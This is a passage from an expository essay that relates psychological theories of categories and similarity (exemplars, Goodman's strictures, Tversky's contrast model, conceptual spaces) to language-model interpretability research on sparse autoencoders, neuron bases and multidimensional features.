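For 1010, the head's output is 0.85d_A + 0.15d_B. The head retrieves exemplars, and its output is a sum of two feature directions scaled by their strengths, as the LRH requires. The exemplar account and the LRH are compatible because the exemplar account can describe how a network computes a feature's strength, and the LRH can describe how the network stores the result.

Psychologists had described memory in similar terms long before transformers. In Hintzman's 1986 theory, every experience leaves its own trace. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and retrieves a blend of them. Hintzman presented this as the exemplar approach taken to its logical extreme. Attention differs from this in that a head retrieves from the text in the model's context, whereas Hintzman's theory covers a lifetime of experiences. Training also shapes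 the queries and keys separately, so a head may attend to something quite unlike the current word, such as a verb's subject when the current word is the verb.

### The missing corner

Experiments on generalization can show whether a learner relies on exemplars. Suppose the items 00 and 01 belong to A and 10 belongs to B, and the learner has never seen 11. A learner who has found the rule that the first attribute determines the category will put 11 in B. In the context model, with s at 0.3, the similarity of 11 is 0.3 to B and 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39 to A, so P(B) is only 0.43.

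People don't always follow the exemplar prediction in designs like this. Conaway and Kurtz trained people on an exclusive-or problem with one of the four items left out. If 10 and 01 belong to B and 00 to A, the unseen item 11 is much closer to the members of B, and the context model assigns it to A with a probability of only 0.13. But some learners completed the exclusive-or pattern by choosing A. This result also counts against prototype models, since they too classify new items by their distance from stored points.

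Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a missing-corner test on transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*. Small transformers trained on artificial data mostly generalized by the rule when they had learned the categories during training. When the examples appeared only in the input, they mostly generalized by similarity to the examples, as one would expect if attention retrieves exemplars. Language models trained on ordinary text, however, often followed the rule even with examples in the input, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suspected that models learn to do this from the many rule-like regularities in language, and training on artificial data with similar regularities had the same effect.

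Later work also found that the difference between learning from training and learning from the input depends on the task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave language models the same facts either through further training or in the input. The models often drew simple inferences, such as reversing a relation, more flexibly when the facts were in the input. So neither route always produces exemplar-based or rule-based generalization.

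The missing corner is also a useful test of the LRH. If a network has a separate direction for the first attribute and the category depends only on that direction, the network should classify 11 correctly without having been trained on it. If the answer depends on similarity to stored combinations, the second attribute will bias it towards A. A linear probe could fit the three trained combinations perfectly in either network, so researchers need to leave some combinations out when they fit a probe and then test it on those.

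## Who chooses the features

Every calculation so far has started from a finished list of attributes. The family-resemblance scores used five attributes of birds chosen in advance, and Medin and Schaffer designed their cards to vary in exactly four ways. The next objection is that a list of attributes explains little about a category until someone has decided which attributes belong on it.

### Plums and lawnmowers

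The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). One of his examples is luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the shape, colour and make of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about their destination. Two bags can therefore be alike for the pilot and different for the passengers. Goodman concluded that a statement that two things are similar is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect.

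His last stricture was that nobody can measure similarity by counting shared properties. Suppose that any group of things counts as a property, and take six animals: the robin, sparrow, crow, duck, penguin and bat. A property that the robin and the sparrow share can include or leave out each of the other four animals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such properties. The robin and the bat also share 16, and so does every other pair. With n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The robin is more like the sparrow than like the bat only if some properties, such as "has feathers", count for more than others, such as "is a robin, a duck or a bat".

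One might object that the second of these isn't a real property, but in 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the same point with properties that are real. A plum and a lawnmower have an endless number of properties in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and also less than 10,001. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and both can be dropped.

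The students whose lists Rosch and Mervis used did not write down that a chair weighs less than 10,000 kilograms. They listed what seemed worth mentioning. The high correlations with typicality show that these attributes are the right ones for predicting typicality, but don't explain how the students picked them. The argument in full is:

1. Any two things share an unlimited number of properties.
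2. How much they overlap therefore depends on which properties count, and for how much.
3. Definitions, prototypes and exemplar models all take the properties as given. (The attention weights in exemplar models only adjust the importance of attributes that are already on the list.)
4. None of these accounts therefore explains by itself why some things form a category and others don't.

The argument seems right, but it shows that the accounts are incomplete, not false. Murphy and Medin themselves proposed adding people's theories about the world.

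### Attributes that learning creates

Another remedy is to let category learning produce the attributes, as Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut proposed in *The Development of Features in Object Concepts* (1998). They argued that people come to see new attributes when the existing ones can't separate two categories. Most models of categorisation instead assume a fixed stock of attributes, from which learners select and weight the useful ones. Schyns and colleagues argued that no fixed stock is likely to contain all the attributes that future categories will require.

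Schyns and Luc Rodet had tested the idea a year earlier with pictures of invented "Martian cells". One category contained a blob x, another a blob y, and a third both blobs joined. People who learned the two single-blob categories first tended to see the joined shape as two parts, while those who started with the joined category tended to see it as one. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the order of learning had changed the list of attributes.

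A neural network resembles these learners more than it resembles a model with a fixed stock of features, because nobody gives it a list of properties to encode. Training adjusts a language model's weights to improve its predictions of the next word, and properties that help with this tend to end up in its activation vectors. The model is therefore more likely to encode whether a text is in French, which affects almost every prediction, than whether it contains an odd number of e's, which affects hardly any. The training task and texts determine which properties are relevant, as the pilot's job does for the luggage.

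Under the LRH, therefore, no theorist has to choose which properties a network encodes. Relevance still depends on a purpose, and a network trained on another task might encode other properties, but which properties a given network encodes is a fact about that network. Researchers do have to choose, however, when they try to list those properties.

### One vector, many dictionaries

Suppose objects come in ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, and a network represents each object as the sum of one direction for its colour, one for its shape and one for its size, all at strength 1. An SAE could rebuild every vector exactly with any of these sets of latents, or *dictionaries*:

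| Dictionary | Number of latents | Active per object |
|---|---|---|
| one latent for each colour, shape and size | 30 | 3 |
| one for each pair of colour and shape, and one for each size | 110 | 2 |
| one for each complete combination | 1,000 | 1 |

The first dictionary is the smallest, and the last gives the shortest descriptions. A researcher who trains an SAE sets the number of latents, and either how many may be active or how heavily to penalise activity. These settings favour one dictionary over another for the same vectors. Without a preference for few active latents, infinitely many dictionaries would be exact, because any complete set of axes can describe any vector.

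*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. Evidence from language models suggests that the sets SAEs find have none of these three properties.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

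To test uniqueness, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same network with the same texts in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Since latents have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so as to maximize the average similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

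The SAEs shared 42% of their latents when they had about 32,000 on a layer of Pythia 160M, but only 30% when they had 131,000 on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine near 0.7, so chance does not explain the matches. But most latents had no close match, and even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE did not occur in any of the other eight.

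Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. One latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Other latents were nearly the same in both SAEs, such as the one for adverbs of frequency like "often". Someone who had trained only one of these SAEs couldn't tell from its descriptions which latents another run would repeat.

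Longer training made the SAEs more alike, while more latents, or more active latents, made them less alike. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength were more alike than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of small SAEs with the older penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. The study estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but they tended to lie in regions that did reappear from run to run. Two SAEs can apparently describe the same region with different latents, much as two people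 can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. On this reading, the region is a property of the network, while the choice of axes within it depends on the SAE.

### Blue squares and Einstein

An SAE's size also changes its dictionary. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, this latent had split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. This is called *feature splitting*. It would be harmless if a larger SAE only added detail.

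To see what else changes with SAE size, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now included twice. The smallest SAE was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest had no close counterpart in it. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

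Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which simple splitting doesn't predict. Leask and colleagues explain this with a version of Smith's coloured shapes. A larger SAE can describe a blue square with a single "blue square" latent instead of one for blue and one for square. SAE training rewards the shorter description, even though the network has learned nothing new.

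To test whether real latents had parts, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* used 2,304 latents to describe the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of a similar size, and replacing the parts with those latents reduced accuracy only a little.

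This is good evidence that many latents can be divided into parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another was missing. Some of the parts are also odd. Those for the Android operating system latent included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As Grindrod's printed columns showed, a part can help reconstruct something without belonging to its meaning.

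A familiar concept can also be spread over several latents. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on two models' vectors for them. Most latents responded to only one of the four properties. But a probe for a property generally kept improving until it used about ten latents, so a concept the researchers had listed as one item, such as past tense, corresponded to several items in the SAE's list.

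These results undermine the assumption that an SAE's latents are the network's features, and therefore the hope that one SAE can provide a complete list of those features. They don't contradict the LRH formula, because every vector can be built from six colour and shape directions even if an SAE finds nine colour-shape combinations.

### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that there is one correct dictionary, whose features they call *atomic*, and that larger SAEs recover more of it. They assume the strong LRH, in which at most K of M features are active on any input and their directions stay distinguishable in superposition. They also assume that the features are *rich*, meaning that every possible set of K features occurs together on some inputs, and that their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all.

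Given these assumptions, they proved that the atomic dictionary is the only one of its size that describes every input exactly with at most K active features. No dictionary of any size can do this with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features on some inputs, as the "sidewalktree" example illustrated.

The "blue square" dictionary doesn't contradict this, because the coloured shapes aren't rich. The dictionary describes every object exactly with one active latent instead of two, but only because blue and square always had a strength of 1. Every blue square therefore lay on a single line, which one latent could cover. If the strengths can vary, an input might have blue at 1 and square at 0.4, and that vector lies off the line. Adding a latent for each new ratio would never be enough, because there are infinitely many ratios, but separate latents for blue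 and square can handle all of them.

The richness assumption is very strong. With 1,000 features and 32 active at once, there are over 10⁶⁰ possible sets, and every one must occur, including sets that contain both "is in French" and "is in no human language". A finite collection of texts can't satisfy the assumption, because the exemplar-like SAE described earlier, with one latent per text, could represent each text with a single active latent. The theorem is about all the inputs a network could receive, but researchers train SAEs on only a sample of them.

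A second theorem, the *recovery principle*, is closer to practice. It covers SAEs that are too small for the whole dictionary and only approximately rebuild vectors from one collection of texts. Instead of richness, it requires the weaker conditions that, for any two features, each often occurs without the other, and that strengths still vary freely. A feature's *prevalence* is the share of inputs on which it is active. Under these conditions, an SAE with m latents is certain to recover a feature if the feature's prevalence is at least some constant times the combined prevalence of all features after the m most common ones.

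For example, if the prevalence of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the features after the m-th have a combined prevalence roughly proportional to 1/m. The guarantee then covers roughly the √m most common features, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 latents, that is about 100 features. If prevalence falls only as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, the guarantee covers almost nothing. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The principle also requires the researcher to allow the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real network.

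The recovery principle is consistent with differences between SAEs, because they can differ in the rarer features. But it also has consequences that we wouldn't expect from the usual picture of latents as unstable and splitting. Peng and colleagues tested three of these consequences. They had trained their SAEs on vectors for 90 million texts, and the largest SAE had 131,072 latents.

The first prediction is that common features persist as SAEs grow. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for one embedding model and 69% for the other had a match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they are active gave 60% and 66%. The k-means objective does not favor keeping a broad group once it can be divided, and k-means clusters only became narrower as their number grew. However, there are only about 3,000 persistent latents, roughly 2% of the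 largest dictionary, so this result is little evidence about the rest.

Second, SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, depending on the pair. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%.

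The third prediction is that general features that seem to vanish when a latent splits should return once the SAE has enough latents. Suppose a network has features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with only one latent for them will learn a direction close to "pet". With two latents, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can learn all three features.

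The latents for words that start with "a" followed this pattern in one of the models. For each two-letter opening, the table gives the share of inputs with that opening on which the best general "a" latent was active.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as", and each mixed the direction for its own letters with the general direction. SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best at recovering both the general and the specific categories across opening letters, places and biological species.

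But the small SAEs in this comparison could use only 32 latents per text, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the small ones use 128 too, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared at the middle sizes. The limit on active latents therefore seems to have caused most of the splitting. This supports their view that splitting is an artefact of the SAE, but it makes the feature's return weaker evidence about the effect of SAE size.

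Peng and colleagues' account also suggests a reason for Leask and colleagues' results. Leask and colleagues' largest SAE had 128 times as many latents as their smallest, yet the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. On Peng and colleagues' account, such SAEs can use too few latents in each description, so they learn combinations. The comparison of random seeds is evidence against this explanation, because raising the limit on active latents made those SAEs agree less.

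The studies don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, taken from embedding models trained to place related texts close together. Leask, Paulo and their colleagues studied vectors for single tokens, taken from inside models that predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such vectors next. So far, there is fair evidence that a stable core of common features exists in two embedding models, but little evidence that any SAE has a complete list.

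### The network's own units

In late 2026, several researchers proposed avoiding the choice of dictionary by going back to neurons. A *neuron* is a unit in the layers between a transformer's attention steps. It computes one number from the activation vector, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation vector. The neurons already form a dictionary, with their output vectors as the directions and the numbers they compute as the strengths. This dictionary is less arbitrary than a choice of axes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with rotated mixtures of them would change what the network computes.

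Researchers had stopped treating neurons as features because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by their most generous measure.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata blames the tools and the older architectures. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 90% of these outputs in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also retrained an old image model in sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car,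 while large versions had neurons for particular kinds. This resembles splitting in SAEs, except that the fineness of the division depends on the network's size rather than a setting the researcher picks afterwards.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons that were weakest at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text.

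Tigges and colleagues, citing Murphy and Medin, argue that whether a neuron is *monosemantic* (has a single meaning) depends on what counts as one concept. They therefore group a neuron's uses by which other neurons drive it and which receive its output, and only then check whether the texts look alike. By this standard, most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others. This is a sensible answer to Goodman because it specifies in what respect two uses must be similar.

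A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why it matters in which respect things are compared. It is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Most earlier work looked at what makes neurons fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), neurons they selected by description usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a network's own units are not necessarily the best ones for someone else's purpose.

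Grouping texts by similarity gives a different answer. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that sorts the texts that activate a neuron most strongly into five clusters and labels each one. It gave labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles to a GPT-2 XL neuron that the OpenAI project had called possibly monosemantic. Because the method always makes five clusters, its judgment of whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on how similar the labels are when another model represents them as vectors.

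Critics also question whether the neuron dictionary is sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measures how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their error may rise by 2.9%. As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons they need falls from 38% to 22%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active sub-network untouched, and counting it raises the share they kept from about 8% to 18%. By comparison, an SAE typically describes one layer's vector with a few dozen latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), however, finds neurons as sparse as SAE latents, though it traces the computation behind particular behaviours, which takes fewer units than preserving all of a model's predictions.

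Interpretable neurons would not refute the LRH. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which write into vectors of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that something like superposition occurs in these shared vectors, but not among the neurons themselves. In that case, activation vectors could still be sums of many nearly orthogonal directions, with the neurons supplying many of those directions.

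### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons still respond to things with no common property. Cammarata explains this as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's uses grow outward from a core during training, with new uses developing from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The three uses seem to have a family resemblance, in which each shares something with its neighbour but nothing is common to all three. Rosch and Mervis's artificial category of letter strings had the same structure, since its first string, JXPHM, shares no letter with its last, QBLFS.

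However, the two ideas differ over which case is central. Suppose the three uses have two attributes, "contains the letters iy" and "is about making things oneself". Each attribute belongs to two uses, so each has a weight of 2. The family-resemblance scores are then 2 for "iy", 4 for "diy" and 2 for "do it yourself". This makes "diy" the most typical use, although the historical core is "iy". Cammarata's account is closer to what the linguist George Lakoff called a *radial category* in 1987, in which a word's uses extend from a central one by a series of links. Researchers could compare the two rankings with how strongly the neuron fires on each use, or with how much the rest of the network depends on the neuron for that use.

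Goodman's objection also applies to these chains. If any two things share unlimited properties, someone can always find a link between two uses of a neuron after the fact. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, both have two round, shiny things above a horizontal opening. A plausible chain is weak evidence that the neuron's uses developed in that order. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training are better evidence, because they show whether "diy" came between the other two. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A stricter test would mix uses from different neurons at random and measure how often people find equally convincing chains among them.

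## Separate features or continuous dimensions

Most of the accounts so far describe a thing by separate attributes that it either has or lacks. Colours and temperatures fit this format badly because they vary continuously, so some psychologists and philosophers describe things by their positions on a few scales instead. The LRH similarly gives each feature in a neural network its own line, but a network might also place related values, such as the days of the week, around a circle or along a curve.

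### Similarity as distance

Roger Shepard treated similarity as closeness in a mental space. Psychologists estimate such a space with *multidimensional scaling*, which uses judgements of how alike things are to arrange them as points, with similar things close together. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises his main finding, which is that when people learn something about one thing, their tendency to extend it to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance d between the two, like the similarity e^(−d) in Nosofsky's exemplar model.

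Shepard explained this by supposing that someone who finds one berry edible assumes it lies in a region of edible things, but doesn't know the region's size or position. The farther a second berry is from the first, the fewer possible regions contain both. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extended the evidence to natural images, with 2,406 participants.

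Distances have to meet three conditions:

- *Minimality*: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, and no distance is smaller.
- *Symmetry*: the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a.
- *Triangle inequality*: the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements of similarity don't reliably meet any of the three axioms of metric distance (minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality). He thought the case against symmetry was the strongest.

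### Tversky's contrast model

People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely that a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky tested this kind of asymmetry on 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs in opposite orders, and on average gave higher ratings when comparing the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

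Habits of speech might explain these results, so an experiment on letters is better evidence. Tversky and Yoav Cohen briefly showed 32 people two block letters, one after the other, and asked whether the letters were identical. The participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, but only 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

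To explain such results, Tversky returned to lists of attributes. Let A and B be the sets of attributes of a and b. In his *contrast model*, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the attributes that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f adds up the attributes' weights, which reflect how noticeable they are, and θ, α and β are nonnegative constants. Tversky assumed that people who judge how similar a is to b focus on a, which makes α larger than β.

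If each stroke in the letters E and F is an attribute with a weight of 1, the letters share three attributes and E has one more. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The table compares these values with two standard measures for vectors, where E is (1, 1, 1, 1) and F is (1, 1, 1, 0).

| Comparison | Contrast model | Dot product | Cosine |
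|---|---|---|---|
| F to E | 2.8 | 3 | 0.87 |
| E to F | 2.2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| E to E | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| F to F | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The model also does fairly well when asymmetry isn't involved. Tversky had 40 students list attributes of 12 vehicles and 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. The ratings correlated 0.68 with the number of shared attributes and −0.36 with the number of distinctive ones.

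The constants can take many values, and the model doesn't explain why α should be larger than β. One attempted explanation uses a Bayesian model to calculate how likely a second thing is to have a property that the first one has. The result can depend on which thing comes first, because if the first belongs to many categories, there are more ways for the property to be one that the second lacks. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that this model unifies Shepard's and Tversky's accounts of generalisation, but not similarity itself.

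### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality, based on one by William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba and Cuba was politically similar to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He said that such cases don't refute the inequality. Suppose people rate the three dissimilarities as 2, 2 and 8, which violates the inequality because 8 is more than 2 + 2. A rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add 4 to every rating, which gives 6, 6 and 12 and satisfies the inequality.

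Testing the triangle inequality requires a further assumption. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, assumed that distances along a straight line add up, which rules out adding a constant to every distance to make the inequality hold. They used house plants, schematic faces and other stimuli that varied in two attributes people can easily attend to separately. People judged stimuli that differed in both attributes to be more different than the differences in each attribute alone allowed. Tversky and Gati concluded that the triangle inequality and the additivity of distances can't both hold for attributes of this kind.

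Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, instead relied on Shepard's exponential law, which turns the sum of two distances into a product of similarities:

similarity(a, c) ≥ similarity(a, b) × similarity(b, c)

They collected ratings for 19 sets of three countries and 21 sets of other things, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41% of participants violated the inequality, compared with 25% expected from completely random ratings. Violations were significantly above 25% in four of the country sets and ten of the other sets. But 25% may be too low a benchmark, because if the true similarities lay exactly at the limit, small random errors would produce violations about half the time. Only one set (razor, knife and fork) clearly exceeded that, at 59%.

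### What cosine similarity can and cannot do

Researchers usually compare activation vectors by their cosine, which is the same in either order and always 1 for a vector and itself. Cosine therefore can't produce asymmetric similarities, or make E more similar to itself than F is to itself.

The cosine does better with the three countries. Let the first entry of a vector stand for "Caribbean" and the second for "communist", so that Jamaica is (1, 0), Cuba is (1, 1) and Russia is (0, 1). The cosine is 0.71 for Jamaica and Cuba and for Cuba and Russia, but 0 for Jamaica and Russia, where Yearsley and colleagues' inequality would require at least 0.5. The angles between the vectors obey the triangle inequality (45 + 45 = 90 degrees), but their cosines can violate the version for similarities. Yearsley and colleagues favour a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, and its simplest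 version uses squared cosines.

Gati and Tversky found, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, that adding the same attribute to two figures makes them seem more similar. Cosines can also reproduce this effect. Distance can't, because it depends only on how two things differ. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart and have a cosine of 0. Adding a shared third attribute gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are still 1.41 apart but have a cosine of 0.5.

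The remaining effects are within reach of a network's later computation. Since f(A − B) equals f(A) − f(A ∩ B), Tversky's formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

If every attribute has weight 1 and the attributes' directions are at right angles, f(A ∩ B) is the dot product of the two vectors, and f(A) and f(B) are weighted sums of their entries. A network that stores attributes as directions therefore has the information required to compute similarity under the contrast model. Attention can be asymmetric too, because swapping the vectors that supply the query and the key generally changes the attention score.

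The LRH doesn't include a rule for judging similarity, so Tversky's findings don't count against it on either view. Many comparisons with human data treat the cosine as the network's own judgement of similarity, and the findings do count against that practice. Like the cosine, the overlap between active sets that Bolik and colleagues used is symmetric. It is a special case, with all weights equal, of a version of Tversky's model that divides shared attributes by a weighted total.

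*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) builds the contrast model into a neural network layer. The layer learns a set of feature directions and a set of prototypes. An input has a feature if its dot product with that feature's direction is positive, and the size of the product is the feature's strength. The layer outputs the input's similarity to each prototype, computed with Tversky's formula. One such layer can compute exclusive-or, which a linear layer can't, though training sometimes fails to find the solution.

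Replacing the last layer of an image network with one based on Tversky's theory raised its accuracy at identifying bird species from 36.0% to 44.9% when the researchers trained only that layer. When they trained the whole network, accuracy barely changed (83.6% against 83.7%). A GPT-2 model trained from scratch with the new layers had 35% fewer parameters and 7.5% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, but in one test on an already trained GPT-2, perplexity rose by 2.4%. The comparisons were with linear layers, so the gains may come from adding any nonlinear step rather than from Tversky's theory. The new layers also still rely on directions, since they detect every feature with a dot product.

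### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors combined the geometric approach with prototypes. In his theory, a *conceptual space* has *quality dimensions*, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colour. Individual things are points in the space, and concepts are regions. His main condition, which *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* traces to 1990, is that a property is natural only if its region is *convex*. This means that everything between two members is also a member, so if two shades are green, the shades between them are green too.

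Prototypes can generate such regions. Suppose each colour word has a prototype at a point in the space, and every shade belongs to the nearest prototype. As the calculation for prototype models showed, the points nearer to prototype p than to prototype q lie on one side of a flat boundary. Several such boundaries enclose each region, so it is convex and contains its prototype.

This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Suppose distance is instead the sum of the differences on each dimension, as in Nosofsky's model, and the prototypes are (0, 0) and (3, 1). The points (1.9, 0) and (0.9, 2) are both nearer to the first prototype, but the point halfway between them, (1.4, 1), is nearer to the second, so the first prototype's region is not convex. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* calls the evidence for convex regions compelling. Hernández Conde, in *A case against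 convexity in conceptual spaces*, accepts that straight-line distance would guarantee convexity but questions the evidence that mental spaces use it.

A region has limits on all sides, unlike a direction. If temperature lies along a line, a single threshold can separate hot from everything else. "Lukewarm", say from 20 to 30 degrees, needs two thresholds. No weighted sum with one threshold can pick it out, because moving further along the line eventually goes past lukewarm to hot.

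A network can solve this by storing temperature along a curve instead of a straight line, which lets a linear readout pick out a middle range. If it stores each temperature t as the point (t, t²), lukewarm temperatures are those for which 50t − t², a weighted sum of the two entries, is more than 600. The sum is 625 at 25 degrees and only 400 at 10 or 40 degrees. A linear readout can also pick out a range of hues, because hue runs in a circle and one straight cut can separate any arc from the rest.

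### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in language models. They first had to define when a feature really has several dimensions. A multidimensional feature is *reducible* if shifting and rotating its axes can split it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
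- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, might be an example.

An *irreducible* feature can't be split in either way. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Whichever axes one chooses, knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and no line contains a sizeable share of the points. Under the strict definition, seven separate points would still be a mixture, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the rest. Engels and colleagues use two graded scores, one for how much the coordinates depend on each other and one for how many points lie close to a single line.

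To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the vectors rebuilt from three of the groups formed circles, one each for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. By the combined scores, these groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Few of the other high-ranking groups were interpretable, so it isn't clear how common such features are.

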